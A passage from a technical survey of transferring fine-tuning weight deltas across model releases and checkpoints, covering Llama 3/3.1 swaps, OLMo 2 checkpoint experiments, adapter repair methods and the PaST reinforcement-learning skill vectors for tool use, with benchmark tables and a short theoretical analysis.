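| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Medical model on Llama 3 | Medical delta moved to Llama 3.1 | Half medical, half Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six medical and biology tests | 77.5 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 84.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.2 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
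| MATH | 27.6 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.2 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

The moved delta kept about four fifths of the medical model's lead over Llama 3 Instruct, and the model followed instructions much better than before. Mixing in Meta's newer delta added some of the newer general skills but removed more than half of the medical lead. Someone with an old agentic delta might combine it with a new release's own chat training in the same way, but would have to find the right proportions by testing. Cao and colleagues tried only equal halves and gave no tool-calling scores for the medical models.

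### Transfer in both directions

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues at Samsung swapped deltas between these two releases before Cao and colleagues did. Their October 2024 paper, *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, reports swaps in both directions with the 8B models. Adding the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base raised its average over a set of standard tests from 51.6 to 62.0. Adding the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3 base raised its average from 51.6 to 64.3, higher than the 62.9 of Llama 3 Instruct. The older base with the newer delta scored higher than the reverse, so on these tests it mattered more which release the post-training came from than which release the base came from.

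Lin and colleagues got similar results in 2025. Adding the Llama 3 delta to the 8B Llama 3.1 base raised its IFEval score from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 they measured for Llama 3.1 Instruct. It also gained 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. To test transfer from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3, they used Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models that other researchers had post-trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The weights after each stage of Tülu's training are public, so Lin and colleagues could subtract the Llama 3.1 base from each and add the difference to Llama 3. The scores below are for the original models on Llama 3.1, then for Llama 3 with the same delta.

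| Post-training included in the delta | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, moved | IFEval, original | IFEval, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare base) | 56.6 | 55.6 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| The same, then preference training | 84.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (Tülu 3) | 87.9 | 85.1 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| A later version of the reinforcement learning (Tülu 3.1) | 89.9 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 82.6 |

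With the transferred deltas, scores were three to four points lower on GSM8K, about four to six points lower on the harder MATH problems, and almost unchanged on IFEval. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, added four points to the GSM8K score, and that gain remained after the move to Llama 3. However, these were all questions answered in a single reply.

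Backward transfer complicates release testing. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and Tülu 3 several months later, but the new skills could be added to the older base model as soon as they were published. A test in April could not have included this delta because it did not exist yet. Testing each new release would not solve the problem either, because the model that gained the skills was an old release.

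Lin and colleagues also moved deltas between two models that had both had chat training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on instructions in Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, one language at a time, and added each delta to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the Malagasy score rose by 4.7 points, and the Sinhala score did not improve. The initial Turkish score was barely above the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the gain may come from answering in the right form. This setting is closer to an agent developer's situation than the others are, because a company that builds an agent often starts with an Instruct model and will want to move its work to the next one. Since the results were mixed, such a company has reason to test each delta separately.

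### Tool calling after a little more pretraining

In one more experiment, Cao and colleagues changed the base themselves. They wrote a biography of an invented neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy, trained the Llama 3.1 base on it, and added the delta from Llama 3.1 Instruct. With another model judging the answers, both sizes got 76.7% of 60 questions about Dr. Fantasy right. The official Instruct models, which had never seen the text, got none. Most general scores hardly moved, but tool calling fell:

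| Test | 8B, official Instruct | 8B, retrained base plus delta | 70B, official Instruct | 70B, retrained base plus delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |

An 11-point loss on BFCL is surprising after so little training. The 8B model trained for 125 steps on eight chips with inputs of 512 tokens, or about half a million tokens at most. The text is under 2,000 words long, so the training must have repeated it many times. Cao and colleagues suggest three causes for the declines in general: imperfect transfer, variation in the test set-up, and the lack of a final training phase with a falling learning rate. Repeated training on one short text may also have caused damage that a more varied collection would not have.

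Jindal and colleagues used far more text. They trained the Llama 3 8B base on up to a billion tokens of recent news and then added the Llama 3 delta. The resulting model's average score was 63.1, about the same as Llama 3 Instruct's 62.9. When they trained Llama 3 Instruct directly on the same news, its average fell to 58.0. So a much larger change to the base need not harm the transferred skills overall.

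One of their results does look like the BFCL loss. On GSM8K, the model with the delta scored 73.2 under lenient marking, close to Llama 3 Instruct's 75.1. Under strict marking, which requires a set answer format, it scored 49.5 against 75.0. It could still solve the problems but had become much less reliable at following the format. Tool calls also need an exact format, so the same problem might explain why BFCL and HumanEval fell in the Dr. Fantasy experiment while MMLU stayed level. Nobody has checked this by sorting the failed calls by type of error. If this explanation is right, a short round of training on the format might restore the loss, and a low BFCL score would understate what the model could do after that training.

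### Single calls and long tasks

These experiments show that a single addition of an old delta can give a new base nearly the old level of tool-calling ability, if the new base descends from the old one. They only partly answer the question about agents, because API-Bank and the original version of BFCL, which Cao and colleagues cite, both score individual calls. API-Bank also supplies the earlier part of the conversation, so a model never has to deal with its own previous mistakes. An agent has to read what each tool returns, notice when a call has failed, choose another approach, and recognise when the task is finished. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still be poor at all of this. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested their Llama models on a task that requires these skills.

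A further limitation is that the delta comes from Llama 3 Instruct, a chat model that could call tools but that Meta had not trained to work through long tasks. Its input limit was 8,000 tokens, which a few dozen rounds of tool results would easily fill. The Llama 3.1 base accepts 128,000 tokens, so an agent built on it would spend much of a long task reading inputs longer than any the old post-training had covered. The delta might work just as well on those inputs, since the new base has learned to handle them, but none of the twelve benchmarks would show whether it does.

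## OLMo 2 checkpoints: how far a base can move before the transfer fails

The move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is a single case, and Meta has not said how much training separates the two bases. Finding where the method stops working requires a series of bases separated by known amounts of training. Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, an open model for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes weights from many points in pretraining. They treated five of these checkpoints as successive releases, fine-tuned each on the same data, and added each delta to the other four checkpoints.

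OLMo 2's base training has two stages. According to the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the first takes at least 90% of the computation and uses mostly web text. The second, called mid-training, uses synthetic mathematics and the best web documents, while the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) falls to zero. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up about a fifth of the 50-billion-token version of this mixture. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from steps 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 of the first stage, the last of which is its final step. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of mid-training, at steps 6,000 and 12,000.

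Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on 220,000 mathematics examples from the Tülu 3 training data, going through them about once. The table gives the resulting scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Base | Alone | + delta 1 | + delta 2 | + delta 3 | + delta 4 | + delta 5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
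| Checkpoint 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

In the bottom row, checkpoint 5 scores 65.5 alone and 77.1 with the neighbouring checkpoint's delta, slightly more than after its own fine-tuning. With delta 3, it gets about half the benefit of fine-tuning. With delta 1, its score falls to 19.6, even though that delta came from the same 220,000 examples and fits the same matrices.

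### Closeness and strength

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between bases that are close together. Deltas mostly improve scores when moved among checkpoints 1 to 3 or between 4 and 5, but only delta 3 improves them when moved from one group to the other. Results are similar on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where checkpoint 5 scores 16.6 alone, 34.2 with delta 4 and 15.6 with delta 1.

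The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor predictor of whether a delta will transfer between them. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, and delta 2 adds 15 points to checkpoint 3's score. Checkpoint 4 is only 6,000 steps after checkpoint 3, but the same delta lowers its score by 39 points. Those 6,000 steps introduced new kinds of data, including a large amount of mathematics, and raised the base's own score from 24.4 to 64.5.

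Their second conclusion is that weak bases gain little. Even with the best available delta, checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 stay 20 to 26 points below direct fine-tuning, while checkpoint 4 comes within 2.8 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that a base must be capable enough before it can use a moved delta effectively. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a base's capability from that of the number of training steps between checkpoints. The weak checkpoints are about 300,000 steps from their nearest neighbours in the first stage, whereas checkpoints 4 and 5 are only 6,000 steps apart, in a period when the learning rate was falling. A fair test would give checkpoint 1 a delta from a checkpoint a few thousand steps later. The strong checkpoints also have less to gain from fine-tuning, so their shortfall in points will look smaller. Delta 2 gives checkpoint 3 only 43% of the gain from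 direct fine-tuning, but delta 3 gives checkpoint 4 even less, at 37%.

Another possible reason why deltas 4 and 5 do nothing for checkpoint 3 is that they lack much of the mathematics it needs. A delta contains only what its own base lacked, and mid-training had already taught checkpoints 4 and 5 much of the mathematics that checkpoint 3 had to learn in fine-tuning. Likewise, if a developer puts agentic tasks into mid-training, as Reflection did with Beam, the later agentic delta may be useful only on bases that had similar training.

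### Full post-training on the same model

Lin and colleagues also moved deltas from OLMo 2's own post-training, which has the same three stages as Tülu 3's: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Each delta below is the weights at the end of a stage minus the base weights, so it includes the changes from earlier stages.

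| Base | GSM8K alone | + supervised delta | + delta up to DPO | + full delta | IFEval alone | IFEval, + full delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 31.7 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 |
| Step 7,000 of mid-training | 63.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 72.1 |
| Final OLMo 2 7B (no transfer) | 67.2 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 23.0 | 75.6 |

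The full delta works almost as well on the mid-training checkpoint as on the final base. The mathematics deltas from mid-training did not improve checkpoint 3, but the full post-training delta raises its IFEval score by 52.6 points, the same gain that post-training gave the final model. On GSM8K it adds 15.8 points, against 18.1 for the final model. So a delta can transfer from mid-training back to the first stage, and checkpoint 3's final mathematics score is low mostly because the checkpoint was weak at mathematics before the delta was added.

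The reinforcement learning stage may be more fragile. It added 2.8 points on GSM8K to the original model and 2.9 to the mid-training checkpoint, but nothing to checkpoint 3. A three-point difference on one test is weak evidence, however. On Llama 3, the Tülu 3.1 delta kept most of its benefit even though it included reinforcement learning by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem.

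The weakest checkpoint gives the clearest evidence that a base needs a minimum level of ability for the transfer to work. It scored 25.0 on MMLU, as expected from guessing, and adding the full delta reduced the score to 1.4, presumably because the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise.

### Linear mode connectivity

Lin and colleagues explain their results by linear mode connectivity, a property of pairs of trained networks. Take two sets of weights and average them in every proportion, from all of the first to all of the second. The pair is linearly connected if none of the averages performs noticeably worse than the two originals. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this by the height of the error barrier:

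$$
\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}
$$

Here E is the error rate of a network with the given weights. Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. When they made the copies at the start of training, averaging the two copies' weights gave a network that did no better than guessing in most cases, although both copies had learned the task. When they made the copies 3% of the way through training for a small network, or 20% for a larger one, the barrier practically disappeared. Early training seems to settle which part of the network will do what, and copies made after that share the same arrangement.

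*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers usually observe linear connectivity either when networks share an early history or when somebody reorders the units of one network to match those of another. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that wide networks and long training also favour linear connectivity, which makes it more likely in large language models. OLMo 2 is an example, because its developers ran mid-training several times from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights to make the final base.

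*Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested both connectivity and transfer on a language model. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, one after the other. They then fine-tuned the original and an updated version for the same task and averaged their weights. The averaged model performed only slightly worse than the two fine-tuned models. When they replaced the updated version with a RoBERTa they had pretrained from scratch, the averaged model's performance collapsed.

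They also applied the old fine-tuning directly to the updated model. Performance fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above the updated model's performance without fine-tuning. As with OLMo 2, the kind of training data mattered more than the amount. The old fine-tuning worked best on the last version, which had trained the longest but most recently on news, the material most like RoBERTa's original data.

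These results also show that linear connectivity doesn't guarantee a good transfer. The averages stayed good throughout the biomedical training, but the directly applied fine-tuning lost much of its value early on. An average lies between two models that were each fine-tuned separately, whereas a transfer adds one model's fine-tuning to the other's base. Lin and colleagues inferred connectivity from the success of their transfers and reported no averages between the OLMo 2 checkpoints. Their evidence therefore supports the looser claim that closeness helps, but doesn't show whether an averaging test could predict a failed transfer.

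### Why distance hurts

A short calculation shows where the damage comes from. As before, θ stands for the weights of the old base, δ for the update and τ for the delta. Let f be one of the model's outputs, such as the score it gives to a particular next token. A second-order expansion around the old base gives

$$
f(\theta+\delta+\tau)\approx f(\theta)+g^{\top}\delta+g^{\top}\tau+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\tfrac12\,\tau^{\top}H\tau+\delta^{\top}H\tau
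$$

The vector g lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The matrix H has an entry for each pair of weights, which measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Subtracting the new base's own output, f(θ + δ), leaves the effect of the delta:

$$
f(\theta+\delta+\tau)-f(\theta+\delta)\approx\underbrace{g^{\top}\tau+\tfrac12\,\tau^{\top}H\tau}_{\text{effect on the old base}}+\underbrace{\delta^{\top}H\tau}_{\text{cross term}}
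$$

If the cross term is zero, the delta has exactly the same effect on the new base as on the old one. Otherwise the cross term is the error, and it doubles if the base moves twice as far in the same direction or if the delta is twice as large. The error is small when the weights that the update changes interact little with those that fine-tuning changes. For large changes, the approximation becomes inaccurate because it omits higher-order terms.

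The smallest model in which this happens has two weights, one applied after the other:

$$
y=w_2\,w_1\,x
$$

Suppose both weights in the old base are 1, so that y = x, and fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the first weight so that the model outputs 1.5x. The table shows the result of adding the same 0.5 to the first weight of other bases that also compute y = x.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output before | Output after adding 0.5 to w₁ |
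|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old base) | 1 | x | 1.5x |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | x | 1.56x |
| 0.5 | 2 | x | 2x |
| −1 | −1 | x | 0.5x |

In the third row, the second weight has risen by 1, so the cross term is 1 × 0.5 × x = 0.5x, which accounts for the excess over the intended 1.5x. Fine-tuning that base directly would have added only 0.25 to the first weight. In the last row, the delta moves the output in the wrong direction. All four bases give the same answers (up to rounding), so testing the bases alone would not show which ones the delta works on. A tester would have to inspect the weights, or add the delta and test the result.

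Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, make a related calculation starting from the new base. To first order, adding τ changes the new base's loss on the task by the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the delta. Wherever the gradient and the delta have the same sign, that part of the delta raises the loss. The delta's signs come from fine-tuning the old base, so they may be wrong for the new one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) shows how the delta depends on the old base by writing it as a sum of products of the source model's activations and gradients. In the small example, the gradient for the first weight contains the second weight as a factor, so a base with a different second weight needs a different change to the first.

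### Starting further training from a moved delta

If some training on the new base is possible, even a harmful delta can be a useful warm start. Lin and colleagues added each delta to each OLMo 2 checkpoint and then fine-tuned the sum on the same mathematics examples. On GSM8K, every combination ended up above ordinary fine-tuning. For checkpoint 5 the results were as follows:

| Starting point | Before training | After training |
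|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 5 alone | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| + delta 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| + delta 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| + delta 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| + delta 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

The two deltas that had ruined the model led to better final scores than the one that had worked at once. The initial failure was therefore shallow, and the score of 19.6 right after adding delta 1 was a poor guide to what the model could do after fine-tuning. Training also converged faster from the base plus a delta than from the base alone. The combination of checkpoint 5 and delta 4 did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on three tests outside the training data. It scored two points higher on hard science questions, two points lower on word problems about tables, and nearly the same on elementary arithmetic problems.

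Part of the gain may come from more training. A model that starts from a moved delta benefits from two rounds of training on the same examples, one on the old base and one on the new, while the model it is compared with had only one. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with a bare base trained on the examples twice. This makes little difference to someone who already has the delta, because the first round is already done.

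The same idea extends to a series of releases. Lin and colleagues fine-tune the first base, compute the delta, add it to the second base, fine-tune again, and compute a new delta from the result to carry to the third:

$$
\Delta_{i-1}=M^{*}_{i-1}-M_{i-1},\qquad M^{*}_{i}=\text{fine-tune}\big(M_i+\Delta_{i-1}\big)
$$

M is a base model and M* is its fine-tuned version. Each delta (weight difference) builds on all the earlier rounds, while in the simpler alternative it comes from fine-tuning only the previous base.

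| GSM8K after fine-tuning | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Delta from the previous base only | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Delta carried through all earlier bases | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Carrying the delta forward helped checkpoint 3 considerably. For checkpoints 4 and 5, the two ways of reusing deltas differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to matter on a test of about 1,300 questions. Both beat training without a reused delta by around two points. An agent developer could follow the same procedure and run a shorter round of training for each release, though Lin and colleagues tried it only with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

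### Repairing LoRA adapters after an update

Companies that offer many specialised versions of one model usually keep a LoRA adapter for each, and updating the base model affects all of them. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours per update.

They first measured what happens without retraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same sequence of subjects Qin and colleagues used, and attached an adapter trained for MMLU on the original model to each updated model. Each updated model did worse with the adapter than the original had, but better than without one. The version that had just been trained on news again did best, even though it was the last in the sequence.

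The comparison with the base model without an adapter is not very informative. Xu and colleagues report an MMLU score of 26.2 for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, about what guessing would yield, while Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same model with a different set-up. The low score is probably due to answer format again, and an old adapter could beat it just by correcting the format.

ReLoRA repairs an adapter in two steps. The first builds a starting point from the old adapter and the update to the base:

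$$
\text{initial adapter}=\alpha\cdot\Pi(\text{base update})+\beta\cdot\text{old adapter}
$$

The operation Π compresses the base update to the rank of the adapter. To choose α and β, the method tries 20 pairs of values on 512 examples, using earlier results to pick the next pair. The best β was always between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked better when amplified. The best α was between 0.1 and 0.7. Since the new base already contains the update, a positive α moves the weights somewhat further in the same direction.

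In the second step, the adapter trains on the task with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The penalty is strong at first, which brings performance back quickly, and then drops to a tenth so that the adapter can improve further. The table shows the results for six classification and multiple-choice tasks after Llama 3.1 8B was updated with a public instruction dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MMLU | Total time for six adapters |
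|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter from scratch | 88.8 | 81.4 | 210 hours |
| Old adapter, then ordinary fine-tuning | 89.2 | 82.5 | 111 hours |
| ReLoRA | 89.9 | 83.9 | 91 hours |

Most of the saving comes from starting with the old adapter. ReLoRA's additions save another 20 hours and gain 0.7 points. The total speed-up of 2.3 times is a safer figure than the 8.9 times that Xu and colleagues also report for reaching 91% accuracy on one of the tasks. They put the time to reach that accuracy from scratch at 255,328 seconds, or 71 hours, but list only 47 hours for the complete training from scratch on that task.

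The updates in these experiments were also mild. Xu and colleagues lacked the hardware to train all of the base's weights, so they simulated each update with a rank-64 LoRA. A real release changes the weights with far fewer restrictions, and may leave an old adapter less useful as a starting point.

### Training adapters to survive an update

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, tested real model releases, including the update from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, which they describe as continued pretraining. Their method, Trans-PEFT, changes how the adapter is trained on the old base so that the adapter needs no changes when moved to the new one.

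They first trained the same kind of adapter on both versions and compared the activity inside the two models. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, and many researchers regard it as the main store of knowledge. The attention parts behaved similarly in the two versions, but the feed-forward parts did not. An ordinary adapter learns to work with particular feed-forward units of the old base, and those units may do something else after an update.

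Trans-PEFT makes these units unreliable during training. At each step it switches off a random selection of units within the feed-forward parts, and sometimes a whole feed-forward part:

$$
\text{output}=z\cdot\big(\sigma(XW_1)\odot m\big)W_2
$$

X is the input, σ is a simple non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward matrices with the adapter's changes included. The list m has a zero for each unit that is off, and z is zero when the whole part is off. In the commonsense tests, dropping whole parts with a probability of 0.2 worked best, and higher values interfered with learning. Each random mask acts like a temporary change to the base. An adapter that works under many such changes should depend less on any one feed-forward weight, which would make the cross term smaller when the base is actually updated.

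| Base and adapter | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, ordinary adapter | 81.0 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5, old ordinary adapter | 40.0 | 32.1 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5, old Trans-PEFT adapter | 84.6 | 47.7 | 79.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5, newly trained adapter | 84.9 | 49.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The ordinary adapter lost half its GSM8K score when moved, while the Trans-PEFT adapter came close to a newly trained adapter in mathematics and beat it in programming. Three more runs with different random seeds gave similar GSM8K scores, 34 to 41 for the ordinary adapter and about 85 for Trans-PEFT. Moving from InternLM2 to InternLM2.5, another pair of 7-billion-parameter models, produced a similar gap, with scores of 39.5 for the ordinary adapter and 77.6 for Trans-PEFT.

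The ordinary adapter failed very unevenly, and its programming scores even rose. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, another ordinary adapter scored 73.1 on Qwen2 and 18.1 on Qwen2.5. Guessing would score about 50, so the model had probably stopped answering in a format the scoring program accepted. An agent with the same fault would fail at its first tool call, even if it could still plan well. Trans-PEFT raised the BoolQ score on Qwen2.5 only to 63.3.

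Gu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the loss can change after an update. The limit is the sum of three terms, one each for the shift in the feed-forward weights, the distance between the old adapter and the ideal new one, and the amount of masking. More masking directly raises the third term, so the formula alone doesn't show that masking helps. A control experiment provides better evidence, because the adapter transferred as badly as an ordinary one when they applied the masking to the attention parts of a DeepSeek model instead.

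Trans-PEFT adds no computation to the original training and avoids a second round, which took 14 to 24 GPU-hours per adapter in the commonsense tests. But a developer has to train the adapter with it before the base is updated, so it can't help adapters already trained without it. Gu and colleagues don't expect it to work when a developer pretrains the next base from scratch.

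## Tool use and reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

In most transfers so far, the delta came from supervised fine-tuning or from several stages of post-training combined. For an agent, the expensive reinforcement learning stage is the part most worth reusing. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to transfer that part alone in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), is the closest test so far of moving an agent's skill by adding a weight difference.

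### The skill vector

An agent has to know its tools, including what arguments each one takes, and use them competently, for example by reading an error message before trying again. Supervised fine-tuning on the documentation teaches knowledge of the tools with fairly little compute. Tang and colleagues wanted to teach competent use by reinforcement learning once, on one set of tools, and reuse the result on other sets.

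They start by fine-tuning a base model on the source documents, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The skill vector is the change made by the second step alone:

$$
v=\theta_{S}^{\text{RL}}-\theta_{S}^{\text{SFT}}
$$

Here S stands for the source tools and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. Next they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base on the documents for the target tools, T, and add the vector:

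$$
\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{T}^{\text{SFT}}+\lambda v
$$

λ was 1 throughout. Subtracting the fine-tuned weights instead of the original base weights removes what the model learned from the source documents before reinforcement learning. It can't remove anything specific to those documents that the model learned during reinforcement learning.

Iterative refinement is meant to deal with that remainder. Tang and colleagues split the source documents into batches. In each round, they fine-tune the original base on a new batch, add the vector from the previous round, run reinforcement learning, and subtract the newly fine-tuned weights from the result to get the next vector. Behavior that helped only with the first batch gets no reward on the second, so further training should gradually remove it.

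The test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model saw the passages only during fine-tuning and had to answer from memory.

| Skill vector | Fine-tuned on 1 passage | On 200 passages | On 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| One round, 50 source passages | 50.8 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| One round, 100 source passages | 49.9 | 58.3 | 47.1 |
| Two rounds, 50 source passages each | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

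The vector helps in every column. The second round helps clearly in the first column, not at all in the second and slightly in the third. On LooGLE, a similar test with documents averaging over 21,000 tokens, ten source documents were split across one, five or ten rounds, with the total amount of reinforcement learning held fixed. Accuracy was 42.9% with one round, 45.3% with five and 42.1% with ten. So refinement adds a few points, but batches of a single document are too small.

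### From film tools to 20 other categories

For tool use, Tang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 APIs (the requests that an online service accepts from other programs). They ran reinforcement learning on one category, Movies, which has 111 APIs, and tested on 20 categories not used in the reinforcement learning.

The prompt listed only API names, so the model had to rely on its fine-tuning for the arguments. For each category, it had trained first on the documentation, rewritten as descriptions and question-answer pairs, and then on the opening steps of example tasks, which taught the format of a tool call. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini simulated the real services by checking each call against the documentation and returning either a plausible result or an error.

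A working call added 0.1 to the reward, a failed one subtracted 0.1, and a malformed call or an invented API name subtracted 0.2. Finishing the task deliberately added 0.2, while reaching the limit of five turns subtracted 0.5. GPT-4.1 then judged the whole attempt and added up to 1 point for resolving the user's request.

With the Movies skill vector added, average success in the 20 other categories rose from 21.9% to 32.2% over three runs. There were only 189 test requests, 3 to 44 per category, so the results for single categories are unreliable. In the SMS category, for instance, the rise from 0 to 11.1% reflects one success in nine attempts. But success rose in all 20 categories, which would be very unlikely if the vector had no effect.

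In one example, a user wanted to download two items from a private Instagram account. Without the vector, the model received an error saying that the account was private, then called three APIs that don't exist, the first named "newapi". With the vector, it tried the second link, got the same error, and told the user that the account was private. The tool-calling tests on Llama 3.1 couldn't have detected this difference because they scored individual calls.

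It is unclear how much of the ten-point gain comes from better judgement of this kind. The fine-tuned model without the vector had seen only the opening steps of example tasks, and reinforcement learning was the first training to reward finishing one, so some of the gain could come from learning when to stop. Tang and colleagues don't break down the failures. They also ran no reinforcement learning in the 20 target categories, so it is unknown how much an agent trained directly on those categories would have gained. Even with the vector, about two thirds of the requests failed.

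### Comparison with reinforcement learning on the target

They did make the direct comparison on LooGLE, using ten test documents.

| Training for the target documents | Accuracy | Time for reinforcement learning on each target document (eight A100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32.9 | 0 |
| The same, then 25 steps of reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 33 minutes |
| 50 steps | 41.2 | 52 minutes |
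| 75 steps | 44.0 | 72 minutes |
| 100 steps | 46.2 | 91 minutes |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus skill vector | 44.6 | 0 |

Adding the moved vector to the target model gives about the same accuracy as slightly more than 75 steps of direct training. That is a good result for simple addition, but the comparison probably overstates it. Direct training stopped at 100 steps, while accuracy was still rising, whereas the vector came from two rounds of reinforcement learning, from which Tang and colleagues chose the weights at steps 120 and 160. With a similar training budget, direct training might have had a larger lead.

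They also varied when the skill was added. Adding the vector after fine-tuning on the target documents gave the 44.6% in the table, while adding it to the base model before fine-tuning gave 36.5%. Fine-tuning the complete source model on the target documents after its reinforcement learning gave 30.3%, worse than with no skill training. As with Huang and colleagues' Chinese chat models, adding the skill last worked best, probably because later fine-tuning overwrites part of it.

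If a model needs more fine-tuning after a weight difference is added, a penalty can protect that difference. In *Cap Vector*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a robot-control model, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra objective that improves its perception of space. They subtracted the first copy's weights from the second's and added the difference to the shared pretrained model. They then fine-tuned the result for new tasks, with a penalty on changes to the weights that the difference had altered most. On a set of longer manipulation tasks, the success rate after 150,000 steps was 86.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 91.2% with the added difference, and 94.8% with both the difference and the penalty.

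### Transfer across knowledge, on one base

In the ToolBench experiment, every model descends from the same copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As with the Chinese chat model, the final model is the base plus two changes, but here the update δ comes from a short round of training on API documentation. PaST therefore shows that a tool-using skill can move to a model that has learned about new tools. Tang and colleagues don't test whether the skill can move to a new release, where δ would also contain everything the developer changed.

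The paper finds that the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), with a cosine similarity of about −0.002 on SQuAD, LooGLE and ToolBench. It concludes that the method works because knowledge and skill occupy separate parts of the weight space and can be combined freely. This explanation might seem to apply to new releases too.

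Unrelated directions would also give a value near zero, since the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.0003 for a matrix with ten million weights. Tang and colleagues anticipated this objection and measured pairs of changes of the same type as a control. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, provides a wider range of values for comparison, from LoRA adapters trained on Qwen3-8B.

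| Pair of weight changes | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, same LooGLE documents | −0.0018 |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, different documents | −0.0007 and −0.0011 |
| Two supervised rounds, different documents | 0.031 |
| Two reinforcement learning rounds, different documents | 0.026 |
| Two random adapters (McClendon) | below 0.0001 in size |
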